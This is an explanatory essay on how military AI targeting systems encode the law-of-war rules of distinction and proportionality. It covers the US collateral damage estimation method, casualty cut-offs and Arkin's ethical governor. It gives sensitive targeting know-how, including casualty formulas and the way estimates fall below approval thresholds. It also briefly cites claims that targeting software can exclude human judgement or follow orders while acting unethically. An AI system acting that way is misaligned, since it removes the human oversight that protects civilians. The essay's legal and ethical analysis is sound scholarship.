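# How military AI targeting systems put distinction and proportionality into practice

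## The law of targeting and where software enters it

Military targeting means choosing whom or what to attack, matching a weapon to the target, carrying out the attack and judging its effect. International humanitarian law (IHL), which soldiers usually call the law of war, limits targeting to protect civilians. Attackers may strike only military targets, and they must not strike when they expect excessive civilian harm. In recent wars, including those in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, armed forces have used artificial intelligence (AI) software to sift surveillance data, propose targets, forecast civilian casualties or compare ways to strike.

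Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a targeting decision that a person formally makes. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) holds that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and judging proportionality whatever technology they use. But when a commander works from a ranked list or a casualty forecast, someone else has already answered part of the legal question in code, perhaps months earlier.

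### Distinction and the rule for cases of doubt

Most of the rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), the first protocol added to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text. Article 48 sets out the basic rule, distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

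The treaty defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few related categories (Article 50), and it prohibits making civilians the object of attack (Article 51). Civilians lose that protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, but only "for such time as" they do so. A farmer who fires a mortar is a lawful target while firing it. Lawyers disagree about how long before and after the act a civilian may be attacked, and about whether support such as driving ammunition to the front counts as direct participation. Article 41 also protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have left them helpless.

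Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law calls these conditions cumulative, so an object that meets only one remains civilian. A road bridge that carries enemy supplies today can meet both conditions, but may meet neither once the front has moved a hundred kilometres away.

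Two further provisions deal with uncertainty. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) requires the attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that the enemy is not using a normally civilian place, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, for military action. The treaty does not express "doubt" as a percentage, so anyone who builds a targeting system has to set one, openly or by default.

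### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule concerns expected harm and anticipated advantage, lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A strike may therefore be lawful despite killing a family nobody could have known about, and recklessness may make a strike unlawful even if no one dies.

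There is no agreed numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm. The rule requires commanders to weigh deaths, injuries and ruined buildings against military advantage, and these have no common unit. Five expected civilian deaths would be hard to justify in a strike on one sentry, but a reasonable commander might accept them to destroy a missile battery about to fire on a city. The ICRC acknowledges in its commentary on the treaty that commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgement, and it appeals to common sense and good faith. Two competent officers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts.

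Article 57 adds precautions that people who plan or decide on an attack must take. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Proportionality then applies to any harm these steps cannot remove. A commander who skips a feasible check has broken the law even if the final proportionality assessment seems acceptable.

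Algeria's declaration on joining the treaty, reproduced in the legal database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, ties "feasible" to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. That reading gives an army much more latitude when it must act quickly under fire than when it has chosen to hurry. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot later plead lack of time. This is directly relevant to AI targeting systems, which militaries buy largely for their speed.

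### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists Ukraine and the United Kingdom as parties. Russia is also a party.

The treaty's core rules also bind states that have not joined it, because those rules are part of customary law, which grows out of practice that states regard as legally binding. The ICRC's online casebook explains that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in parallel as treaty law and as custom, and that the custom covers both wars between states and wars that involve armed groups. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck,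 2012), finds that state practice has established the proportionality rule for both kinds of conflict, in nearly the same words as the treaty. Distinction and the duty to take feasible precautions are also customary rules in both.

States disagree about how far the presumption of civilian status, in the exact form the treaty gives it, binds non-parties. Article 36 requires parties to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Assaad and Dorsey argue that this duty also binds non-parties as customary law, though they acknowledge that scholars debate this.

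### The joint targeting cycle

Armed forces carry out these duties through staff procedures. The American procedure, which NATO's closely resembles, has six phases that can overlap and repeat. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes them in detail. A hypothetical target, a warehouse that may hold rockets, shows what happens in each phase.

In phase 1, the commander sets objectives and issues guidance on targeting priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and who may approve what. Software does little here so far. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes its use at this level as probably more an aspiration than a fact. However, the criteria chosen in this phase can later become the software's settings.

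Militaries use software most heavily in Phase 2, target development. Analysts divide the adversary into systems such as air defence or fuel supply, divide those into components and individual targets, and assess how important and vulnerable each one is. Image recognition can find a warehouse and identify the trucks outside it. Other programs are used to find people. Blanchard and Bruun explain that a system may mark someone as a potential target because data on that person's daily habits correlate with data on known suspects. The result is a target nomination, a person or place put forward as a candidate for attack. Staff officers vet and validate nominations and enter them on target lists. They also keep a no-strike list of protected places that forces may not attack without special review. Software can help rank the remaining targets. Under the doctrine, a target is fully developed only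 if attacking it would comply with the law of war, so the main test of distinction takes place in this phase.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, planners compare weapons that could destroy the warehouse and make a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike will cause. Software matches munitions to structures, models blast and fragments, and combines the result with data on who is likely to be nearby. A smaller bomb or a night-time attack may lower the estimate, and by weighing such options planners carry out their precautionary duty in choosing means and methods.

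The commander decides and assigns forces in phase 4. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Software may suggest which aircraft to send. Formally, the commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage, but may be given figures for both.

Phase 5 covers detailed mission planning and the strike itself. Tracking software keeps a moving target in view and can alert operators when it reaches a given place. The duty to cancel still applies, so if a school bus pulls up at the warehouse, someone must notice and have the authority to stop the attack. In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts judge what the strike achieved, sometimes with programs that compare images from before and after. These programs can count collapsed roofs but can't show who was under them. Unless investigators find out, the next collateral damage estimate will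 rest on the same assumptions as the last.

The time available for targeting varies widely. In deliberate targeting, staffs plan attacks on known targets and work through the full procedure. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24-hour period, and compresses the work into steps called find, fix, track, target and engage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both, but accept that a target found at short notice may go forward with less detail recorded. Fast machine recommendations are most attractive in dynamic targeting, when people have the least chance to check them.

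### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does not have to contain AI, and some definitions include landmines. People make general decisions in advance, for instance about types of target, and the weapon applies them to particular objects. It therefore operates only in the execution phase. A decision-support system can work in every phase. Blanchard and Bruun divide its functions into describing (flagging a truck in a video), predicting (forecasting troop movements) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action).

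If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This difference is the main argument for considering decision support less dangerous, and it assumes that the person is an effective check. Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute that assumption in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue from the reported Israeli use of such systems that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Viveros Álvarez (2024) goes further in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* and suggests that AI in targeting decisions could affect far more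 lives than autonomous weapons.

The same hardware can fall on either side of the boundary between advising and acting. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system itself fires at the selected target. Definitions of decision support can also cover more than advice. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts software that can "act upon information" among AI decision-support systems. A system's use can also change over time. Assaad and Dorsey point to Project Maven, a US program that began as a video-analysis tool and that operators later used for targeting, so a legal review of the original tool might not cover its later use.

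### Three ways a rule becomes software

In practice, a legal rule enters a targeting system as a classification, a numerical threshold or a procedural gate, because programmers cannot code Article 51 as written.

Classification means sorting inputs into categories: tank or truck, member of an armed group or not, barracks or school. It suits distinction because the law also works with categories. But the legal categories depend on function and time, and sensors mostly record appearance and past behaviour. A label such as "military compound" may have been right when an analyst entered it but wrong by the day of the strike. Viveros Álvarez describes a related, hypothetical failure in which a system starts to treat all school buses and ambulances as legitimate targets after enemy fighters have misused one of them, even though the law would require a separate judgment for each vehicle.

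With a numerical threshold, the system or the staff compares a quantity with a fixed value. A program might nominate only people whose score exceeds 0.9. For proportionality, the best-known example is the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Thresholds are quick to apply, treat every unit alike, and allow an investigator to check afterwards whether anyone ignored them. But proportionality compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and a casualty cut-off leaves out the advantage. It can therefore determine who decides on a strike, but not what the right decision is. If the cut-off is five, a strike expected to kill four civilians for a trivial gain stays below it and may well be illegal, while a strike expected to kill six in order to stop a massacre needs higher approval and may be lawful.

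A procedural gate is a step that someone must complete before the process continues, such as a legal adviser's review or a second source of intelligence. Rules that require human judgement over the use of force are a general kind of gate. Israel's official position relies heavily on procedural gates. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE reports that standing procedures confine the Israeli military's AI systems to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. Of the three forms, only the gate leaves people to apply an open-ended standard like "excessive". Its value depends on things a flow chart does not show: what the reviewer can see, how many minutes each case gets, and whether reviewers ever refuse approval.

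Real systems chain the three together, so an error in one can carry into the next. If a classifier wrongly labels the men living beside the warehouse as fighters, the collateral damage estimate leaves them out, the total falls below the threshold, and the case goes to a more junior officer, who sees a low estimate and a confirmed target. This can happen even when each step works as designed. Assaad and Dorsey observe that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into the architecture of such systems, and doubt that doing so is technically possible.

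### Errors, scores and automation bias

A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its output, for instance "rocket launcher, 0.87". The score means an 87% chance of being right only if testers have shown, under conditions like those of the battlefield, that about 87 in every 100 detections with that score are correct. That result may no longer hold in a new season or against a new kind of camouflage.

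The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a detection of something that is not there, as when the software marks a water tanker as a rocket launcher. A false negative is a miss, as when the software fails to detect a real launcher under a net. Requiring a higher score before the software raises a flag generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. False positives endanger civilians when the software is looking for fighters, but false negatives endanger them when it is looking for civilians near a target and misses, for example, a family in a basement.

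Rarity makes false positives worse than most people expect. Let p be the share of fighters in a population, s the share of fighters the system correctly flags, and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags. The proportion of flagged people who really are fighters is then

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a hypothetical city has 100,000 adults, 1,000 of them fighters, and a targeting system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. It flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians. The system has classified almost 99% of the adults correctly, but more than half of the people it flags are civilians. An accuracy figure for a targeting system therefore means little without knowing what its makers counted and in which population.

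Many of these errors arise from the use of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something that cannot be measured directly. Sensors cannot detect membership of an armed group, but software can detect phone contacts, shared addresses and visits to certain places, which correlate with membership to some degree. These signals also correlate with ordinary ties to a fighter, such as being a cousin or grocer. Viveros Álvarez warns that a system could misclassify people because they once attended the same school as an enemy combatant or share an acquaintance with one.

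A human reviewer is supposed to catch such mistakes. The main reason to doubt that the reviewer always will is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag. In what psychologists call an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when an officer approves the strike on the "launcher" although the video on the next screen shows people filling buckets from it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because no alert appeared, as when an analyst does not examine a clinic that opened next door last month because the software has drawn no box around it. Requiring a person to approve every recommendation is meant to prevent errors of commission, but it does not address errors of omission, because in those cases there is no recommendation to review.

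## The US collateral damage method: proportionality turned into a casualty number

The US military estimated civilian casualties with tables, measured distances and multiplication before it used machine learning to find targets. Its procedure, the collateral damage estimation methodology, produces a figure for expected civilian harm but none for the military advantage that commanders must weigh against that harm.

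Two editions of the procedure, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, are public. The 2009 edition merged an earlier manual on casualty estimation with the policy on no-strike lists. The 2015 edition added lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State. US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region, have since worked from a classified successor, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Analysts can apply the method by hand or with software.

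### Five questions and five levels

Staff have to answer five questions before an attack. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could they reduce the damage with another weapon, or by using the same one differently, and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties do they expect? Finally, is the harm excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

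To estimate collateral damage, analysts work through up to five levels. At levels 1 to 4 they look up a collateral effects radius, the distance from the explosion at which the danger falls to an accepted limit. They measure it from the point where the weapon should land, or from the outline of the target, and check whether anything civilian lies within it. If nothing does, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. Otherwise they go up a level, where the choice of weapons is narrower and the radius is usually smaller.

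| Level | Weapon under consideration | Limit of accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon, with some exceptions | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Same as level 1 |
| 4 | A particular warhead, normally set to explode underground or inside the target building | Under 1% structural damage to a civilian building from blast |
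| 5 | The weapon chosen at an earlier level | The casualty cut-off value |

Level 1 includes most of the checks on distinction. Analysts confirm that the target has been positively identified and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. They check whether it also serves civilians, and search the surroundings for places such as schools, hospitals and chemical plants. Without positive identification, they must stop. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target, but gave no percentage. The 2015 edition requires analysts to tell the commander about the added risk if the available imagery is more than 90 days old.

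A "low" estimate therefore means that the risk is below a limit, not that it is zero. The limits also rest on simplifications. For levels 1 to 3, they assume a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, the Joint Chiefs of Staff use structural damage instead of wounds because they assume that civilians are indoors and that collapsing buildings are the main danger to them. They add that debris thrown by the blast has been a significant hazard in practice, although its effects have not yet been characterised.

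Each radius includes an allowance for inaccuracy. Let CE90 be the distance from the aimpoint within which 90% of weapons land, and TLE90 the distance within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time. The total error is then

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²).

If, to use invented values, the weapon error is 6 metres and the error in the target's position is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. A more accurate bomb reduces only the weapon error, so poor coordinates can keep the radius large.

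Planners have five ways to reduce the danger to civilians. They can delay the fuze so that the bomb buries itself before exploding, set it to burst in the air, change the direction of approach, take account of walls that shield civilians, or move the aimpoint. An air burst spares nearby buildings from much of the blast but scatters more fragments over anyone outdoors. Restrictions on an attack may make it less likely to succeed or put the aircrew at greater risk, and the Joint Chiefs expect commanders to balance these risks against the danger to civilians.

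### From floor space to casualties

Analysts reach level 5 when civilian objects remain inside the circle despite these measures. Some targets require a level 5 estimate in any case, including dual-use facilities, which serve both military and civilian purposes. For each affected building or outdoor area, analysts calculate

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

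The number of people comes from a population-density table that each combatant command maintains for its region. The table has rows for types of place, such as apartment blocks, slum housing, schools, hospitals and restaurants, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Analysts may replace the standard figure with better intelligence about a particular building.

The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the strike is likely to kill or injure. It has only two possible values: 1.0 for outdoor areas, dual-use targets, and buildings with any part in the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half touches. For example, a 1,500-square-foot house might have a quarter of its floor space inside the circle and an invented density of eight people per 1,000 square feet. The estimate is 0.75 casualties if only the outer half touches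 the house and 3 if one corner reaches the inner half, so a small shift in the aimpoint can change the result fourfold.

Analysts add up the results, include any involuntary human shields and any forecast casualties from toxic clouds or flooding, and round up to a whole number. The total covers injuries as well as deaths, although people often treat it in public discussion as a forecast of deaths.

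Software made such estimates faster and modelled explosions in more detail. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, The Washington Post described a program that took account of the type of bomb and its angle of approach. Older methods had drawn damage patterns as plain circles, but this program drew irregular blobs that resembled squashed insects, so planners called it "bugsplat". The nickname remained in use for a tool called Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage, one of two programs that the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised in 2009.

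### What the cut-off value decides

At the end of level 5, analysts compare the estimate with the casualty cut-off value. The Secretary of Defense or the President sets this number in the rules of engagement for an operation. If neither has set one, the head of the combatant command may. When the estimate is at or below the cut-off, the target counts as "low", and a commander with authority under those rules may approve the strike. When it is above, the target counts as "high" and the decision goes to the Secretary or the President, unless they have delegated it. If the daytime estimate is above the cut-off but the night-time one is not, analysts mark the target "night attack only" and classify it as low.

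An invented example, simpler than the American worksheet, shows how this works. Suppose the circle covers 0.005 square kilometres of a city with 8,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, so that it holds 40 people. Half of them are present, and the strike harms 30% of those:

0.005 × 8,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6 casualties.

With a cut-off of five, the strike goes to a higher authority. If planners choose a smaller bomb that halves the area, the estimate falls to three and the local commander can approve it. The smaller bomb is a precaution and may spare three people, but nobody has yet weighed the military advantage.

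A population table that is 20% too low can also change who decides on the strike. If the table gives 6,400 people per square kilometre instead of 8,000, the estimate for the original bomb is 4.8, which analysts round up to five, and the strike now passes.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff repeat the proportionality rule in the instructions for level 5 and describe the estimate as one input among several. They do not present the cut-off as a test of legality. However, the fifth question in the general list requires staff to consider both whether the harm is excessive and whether to refer the decision upwards, while the version in the level 5 instructions covers only the referral. The worksheet has columns for floor space, density and casualties, but none for military advantage.

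Rules of engagement are usually secret, so the public record of cut-off values is incomplete. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders in the campaign against Islamic State could, in some areas, approve strikes with up to ten expected civilian casualties. Defense Daily reports that Lloyd Austin, a former head of US Central Command, was known for giving field commanders flexibility when a cut-off would have prevented a strike.

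The best-known public restriction for Afghanistan came from General Stanley McChrystal, who had signed the 2009 instruction as director of the Joint Staff and took command there a few months later. He told leaders to limit air strikes on residential compounds, but the published part of his order contained no casualty figure.

The proportionality rule was the same in all these campaigns, but the cut-offs differed because they reflect how much civilian harm political leaders will let subordinates risk without asking for approval. Israel has reportedly also used casualty ceilings in Gaza.

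### How estimates compare with actual deaths

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders never to treat an estimate as a precise casualty count. Analysts leave out passing cars and pedestrians unless their presence is predictable. They assume that weapons work as designed, and they do not model secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off an ammunition store. Tank guns and most aircraft cannon and rockets need no formal estimate. When time is short, aircrew or controllers near the target may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded form of the method.

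A good test of the method would compare estimates with investigated casualties for a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaint. The best-known public evidence instead comes from reports of civilian casualties. In December 2021, The New York Times published a review of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 such reports since 2014, mostly from Iraq and Syria. The reporter Azmat Khan also visited more than 100 places where strikes had reportedly harmed civilians.

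One of these places was Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas there and reported killing 85 fighters. The Times found that they had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. Misidentification appeared in only 4% of the military's assessments, but at the sites the newspaper visited it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for almost a third of the deaths and injuries.

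Those findings fit a note in both public editions of the method that operational feedback indicates most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. Misidentification is a failure of distinction that occurs before the casualty calculation begins. People mistaken for fighters are not counted, so the estimate can be badly wrong even if every radius and density figure is accurate.

The Times's figures do not give an error rate for the method, because Khan went to places with reported civilian casualties. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* similarly argues that critics of American practice focus on operations that went wrong and neglect those in which efforts to protect civilians succeeded. That is a fair point about sampling, but a strike can also look successful because nobody checked the site.

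According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Another Defense Daily article quotes a proposal to correct errors in both directions. If planners overestimate casualties, they may be holding back unnecessarily, and if they systematically underestimate them, recalibration could fix the error. Both corrections depend on reliable counts of the dead, and the Pentagon has since cut the staff who work on civilian harm.

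### Whether counting displaces judgement

In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to inflate the counts. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) traces "quantification logics" from that war to present-day AI, and argues that heavy reliance on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal. It also emphasises that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, a planner whose casualty estimate falls below the cut-off must still ask whether another feasible step would spare more people.

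In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) develops this objection. Dorsey argues that proportionality requires a judgement about a particular attack in its own circumstances, but a fixed cut-off may lead commanders to approve attacks by checking the estimate against it instead of reasoning about the case. Civilians are then treated as data points, which makes their deaths easier to accept. Dorsey thinks AI will strengthen these tendencies because it produces more estimates, faster, and because its outputs look like optimised solutions. Drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, Dorsey adds that proportionality decisions are meant to be difficult, given what is at stake.

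Dorsey describes the cut-off as a threshold for "acceptable" civilian casualties. Formally, it is a trigger for higher review, as the Joint Chiefs define it. Dorsey's description may still capture how officers behave, if those under pressure treat "no further approval needed" as "lawful". Rumsfeld's unbroken run of approvals in 2003 is a reason to doubt that higher review restrains much, though it doesn't show whether each decision was wrong, or how many strikes commanders altered or dropped to avoid asking for approval. Dorsey's case rests mainly on legal reasoning and research on human judgement. Comparing commanders who have a cut-off with commanders who do not would provide stronger evidence.

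Some advocates of civilian protection want to keep a numerical cut-off. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that a cut-off is a "forcing mechanism". Without one, Holewinski argued, nothing obliges leaders to discuss what level of civilian casualties they would accept before they enter a conflict. A shared method also makes it harder for an officer to approve a strike on instinct. Under the 2015 edition, analysts must tell the commander what assumptions they made and store them in the target's electronic file. An investigator can later examine those assumptions, such as the use of night-time population density for a strike at noon, much more easily than a bare statement that the harm did not seem excessive.

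Both arguments have merit because they concern different parts of the decision. The casualty estimate makes the forecast of harm more rigorous and leaves a record of it, but it does neither for the anticipated military advantage, which a commander can still state vaguely or inflate. Requiring commanders to describe the expected advantage in writing would answer part of Dorsey's objection while keeping the casualty count, but it would not establish how many lives that advantage is worth.

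### Lost water and power

The casualty formula covers people near the explosion, but in cities many others depend on the infrastructure it damages. In *Deciding under algorithms*, the legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon argues that the most severe consequences of attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from prolonged disruption, not from the first blast. A power cut can stop water pumps and disrupt hospitals, and damaged telephone networks delay ambulances. Geairon holds that attackers must include foreseeable indirect effects like these in the proportionality assessment.

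The American method captures some indirect harms. Specialist agencies forecast casualties from toxic clouds and from floods after damage to dams or raised canals, and analysts add these to the total. The method treats the loss of a service differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class power lines that supply civilians as protected objects, and analysts must try to keep them outside the circle. If they cannot, and nothing else civilian is at risk, the result is still "low". For a dual-use power station, the formula counts the people inside the building but not the households that lose electricity.

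Suppose, in another invented case, that a strike on a substation cuts power to 200,000 people and that one in 20,000 of them dies as a result. That is ten deaths, more than the six casualties in the earlier example. They would occur over weeks, in hospitals and homes far from the target. The number would depend on how soon engineers restored power, so a planner might reasonably forecast two deaths or 50.

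Better models could narrow that range. Civilian grid operators already use AI to predict how failures spread, and Geairon suggests that similar tools could estimate how long an outage would last and which hospitals and pumping stations it would affect. With such a forecast, commanders could no longer dismiss the harm as unknowable, so they would be expected to take more care. But wartime data often omit improvised repairs and informal supply routes, and some losses are hard to express in numbers. Geairon gives the example of a school near a military target. If a strike puts the school out of use, children lose their education and the neighbourhood may lose a temporary shelter, even if nobody is hurt. A model that leaves out these losses can give a commander a forecast that looks precise but is incomplete.

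## The ethical governor and later proposals to program the law into weapons

The American estimation method leaves a commander to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software that would make this judgement inside the weapon. He named it the ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and Arkin's laboratory demonstrated a prototype in simulation in 2009. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, published the same year, Arkin argued that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers currently do.

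### How the governor works

An armed robot has a controller that proposes actions, such as turning, climbing or firing. The ethical governor sits between the controller and the weapons and checks every proposal to use lethal force. It can let the proposal through, change the weapon or the release point, or suppress the attack. Arkin meant the governor as one part of a larger design. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* reproduces the summary of an earlier report, in which Arkin also recommended building ethical constraints into the robot's behaviour from the start.

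The governor stores rules as constraints of two types. A prohibition forbids lethal force under stated conditions, and an obligation requires it. Each constraint has a plain-English description, a note of its origin, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the formula is "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark". The governor keeps prohibitions from IHL in a permanent database and the rules of engagement for a particular mission in a temporary one. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, since IHL never requires anyone to attack.

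The robot's perception software supplies the facts. It assigns each potential target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a certainty score λ. Before the mission, someone sets the minimum score τ. The governor permits force only if

1. λ is at least τ,
2. no active prohibition applies,
3. at least one active obligation applies, and
4. a search finds a way to attack that causes an acceptable level of harm.

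If any condition fails, the robot holds its fire. When certainty is too low, it can manoeuvre to get a better look.

The search in step 4 begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program discards any release positions that would break a prohibition and estimates the casualties and structural damage from each of the others. It keeps the position with the least harm and checks that harm against a table of the damage allowed at each level of military necessity. In the prototype, a target with a military necessity of 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 justifies low damage, a 3 or 4 medium damage, and a 5 high damage. If the harm is over the limit, the program tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

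The laboratory invented these values for the demonstration, but they show that the legal judgement is built into the target's grade and the table. Someone grades the target's importance in advance, and the table determines how much civilian harm is excessive for that grade. For a target graded 5, no amount of civilian harm counts as excessive.

People control the governor mainly through its settings. They choose τ, write the rules of engagement and switch constraints on or off, though changing the constraints that encode the law of war requires two-key permission. In Arkin's fuller design, an operator can also forbid a shot that the governor allows or order one that it has suppressed.

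### A convoy beside a hospital

In one of the laboratory's simulations, a drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. Its orders allow attacks inside marked "kill zones", and in one of them it finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The controller proposes a strike because the researchers have set it to attack every enemy target it identifies.

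The perception software has identified the convoy with enough certainty, no prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement require the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor therefore starts its search with the GBU-12, which the researchers gave a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a Hellfire. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because that would violate the law of war, and those that would damage the apartment building, because that is too much harm for a target with a military necessity of 2. It then finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The table allows low collateral damage at this level of military necessity, so the governor lets the drone drop the bomb.

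In the researchers' invented data, the danger to civilians extends 20 feet from a Hellfire's impact and 2,000 feet from a GBU-12's. If each of the four Hellfires had an independent 20% chance of success, firing all of them would destroy the convoy about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A military lawyer might ask whether Article 57's duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm requires an attacker to accept those odds and use the Hellfires. The program never compares the two weapons, because it stops at the first one that passes.

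In another simulation, enemy fighters attend a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor suppresses the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The rule depends on the location, so it would not apply to a funeral in an open field.

### Objections and Arkin's replies

These simulations show that the program applies its rules correctly when researchers supply the facts. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a leading critic of autonomous weapons, argued that a real robot could not obtain those facts. "Target discriminated" requires sensors that can tell combatants from civilians, and Sharkey pointed out that the law does not define a civilian precisely enough for anyone to program.

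Arkin acknowledges that accurate discrimination is a major assumption of the work, but expects engineers to achieve it eventually. Arkin adds that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait or move closer where a frightened soldier might shoot. This is a good answer for a drone that can watch a house for hours, but a weaker one when a person's legal status depends on something they did last week, because further watching will not reveal it.

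Sharkey also separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. Computers can help with the easy problem, which is choosing a weapon and an aimpoint that reduce civilian harm. The hard problem is deciding whether the remaining harm is excessive, and there is no common scale for that. Arkin's search deals with the easy problem, but the values assigned in advance in the table determine the answer to the hard one. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, goes further. He told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative", and that people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them.

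Arkin argues for ethical autonomy by comparing robots with human soldiers, who sometimes commit crimes out of fear, anger or revenge. In his view, a robot doesn't have to be perfect as long as it behaves better than soldiers do. That standard is fair, but testing it would require error rates for soldiers and machines in similar conditions, and the governor's simulations provided neither.

A robot may also misread context and intent. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch imagined a mother who sees her children playing with toy guns near a soldier and runs towards them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier might recognise a frightened parent, while a robot might detect weapons and a person approaching fast. Arkin would limit such robots to narrow missions, such as countering snipers, and use them alongside soldiers. These limits make the problem easier, but they also rule out using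 the robots in many of the crowded places where civilians most need protection. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) applies the objection to current AI, warning that a system can technically follow its orders and still act in ways people would consider unethical.

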